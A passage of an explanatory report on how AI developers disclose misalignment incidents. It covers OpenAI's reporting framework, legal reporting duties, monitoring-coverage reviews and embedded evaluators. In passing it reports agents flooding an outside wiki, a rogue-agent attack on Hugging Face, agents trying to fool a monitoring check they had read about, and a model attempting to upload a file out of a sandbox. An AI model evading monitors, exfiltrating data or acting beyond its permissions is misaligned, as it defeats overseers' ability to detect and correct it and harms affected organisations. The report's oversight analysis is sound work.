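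Results after a fix are the hardest to interpret without the other figures. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times in a month and the monitors catch 30% of the cases. If the developer then halves the misbehaviour and raises the detection rate to 90%, known incidents rise from 30 to 45 even though the models are safer. Some of the recent disclosures may also reflect better searching. A developer that publishes only counts looks worse when its detection improves, which is a reason to publish the detection rate as well.

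### Which incidents reach the public

In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Company officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI's reasons were that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

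Outsiders can learn more from a repeated incident than the second reason implies. If agents post on outside websites again after a developer has described the behaviour, either the developer hasn't fixed the cause or the fix doesn't work.

OpenAI responded with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with the six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. OpenAI aims to publish ready cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify another organisation, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of these, so the framework alone would not have guaranteed an early public account.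 Kwon's promise to immediately notify affected parties fills part of this gap, but it doesn't set a date for telling everyone else.

The framework should still speed up publication of simpler cases. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it often waited to combine several cases in one report. The oldest of the six cases dated from October 2025, 11 months earlier.

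### What the law requires

OpenAI's framework is voluntary, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably meets neither condition.

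The California law requires the largest developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential, so they inform the state but not the public.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for a first report to the EU's AI Office, depending on the type of harm. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Under a five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report a case like Medicare by about 17 August. The code covers a model's whole life, but the law behind it applies to models that a company places on the EU market. It is therefore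 unclear whether the code covers a research model that only the developer's staff ever use, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. California brought its November lawsuit under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

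### A three-week review with a private report

Outsiders can check more if they work inside the company. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a longer review of its internal monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August. They found several gaps in the system as it was at the start of the review, and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

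In March, OpenAI had reported monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The two figures may cover different traffic, so they don't necessarily conflict. But a reader who knew only the March figure could easily have concluded that OpenAI monitored nearly everything its agents did.

The reviewers could see OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI-supplied devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public. CNA says that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose what had been removed. They have not verified OpenAI's fixes.

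Keeping the details private was reasonable while the weaknesses were open, because a full account could have helped an attacker or an agent exploit them. That reason weakens once OpenAI has fixed them. The reviewers could then test the fixes and publish how many worked, without explaining how to exploit the weaknesses.

### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. METR argued in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that ordinary pre-release tests can't show whether a model is behaving better or just getting better at evading monitors. Telling the two apart requires deep access to internal systems.

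In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can talk to freely |
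| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a longer one in early 2027. METR expects to do a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on its scope.

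Critics say this is not what Altman promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reproduces an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack to see what employees tell each other. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

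Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but agrees that they have much less access than an employee. He also reports that three safety researchers think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. OpenAI had recently dismissed the three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with outside collaborators, and Mowshowitz adds that their dismissal could discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors.

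The critics are right about the access, but the publication terms are better than in the summer review. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also explain how removals affect its conclusions and report when OpenAI declines to confirm something, so readers will at least know where the evidence is incomplete.

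None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers an evaluator's main job. Such a check is closer to an audit, which compares a company's records with a rule. For example, an auditor could take every severe alert since August and count how often staff paused the activity within 30 minutes. An audit would need precise rules, and OpenAI's promise to accept no further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" is too vague to check. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI links the four assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

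### Reasons for withholding detail

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, to protect its intellectual property, or when providing it is technically infeasible. Companies also worry that evaluators could take what they learn to rivals. METR accepts part of the case for confidentiality. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details in confidence, and finds it very reasonable for them to check an evaluator's report for accidental leaks.

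Publishing a detailed description of how a check or monitor works may also help later models evade it, since they can read the description. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, tried to fool a check that they had only read about.

These reasons apply well to source code, network layouts and a monitor's exact instructions, but poorly to the figures outsiders most need. Neither an intruder nor a model gains much from knowing that OpenAI ran a million sessions. A rival might learn something about the scale of OpenAI's research from that number, but a rate or a rounded figure would reveal less. Detection rates are more sensitive, because if a developer publishes that its monitor rarely catches one kind of misconduct, an intruder or a model could exploit that weakness. The developer could publish an overall rate and give the breakdown to an evaluator.

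Developers can also describe an incident in detail without compromising security. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's 37-page report notably less technical than the one Hugging Face had published in July, which was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents. It also left out examples of the agents' messages, though its staff had already shown them at a security conference. The prompt matters for judging the cause because Anthropic's reruns showed how much a clear prohibition can change what a model does.

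### How the developers compare

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed accounts of individual failures, while Anthropic has published more of the numbers outsiders need to interpret its incidents, such as how many transcripts it searched and how its models compared on the same tests. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and published its reviews on 20 October and 5 November. But Anthropic has also disclosed late, reporting its January break-in only in September.

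Google and Meta have each acknowledged incidents. In early 2026, both took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR study of the risks from agents inside AI companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The four companies can be compared better from this study than from their own posts, because they all gave the same kinds of evidence to the same reviewer. The study did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

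Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported a misalignment incident of its own months after it happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Information about Alibaba's Qwen3.8 came from another company, Cohere, which said in October that the model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Because Cohere is a competitor, the claim would be more convincing if someone else reproduced the result.
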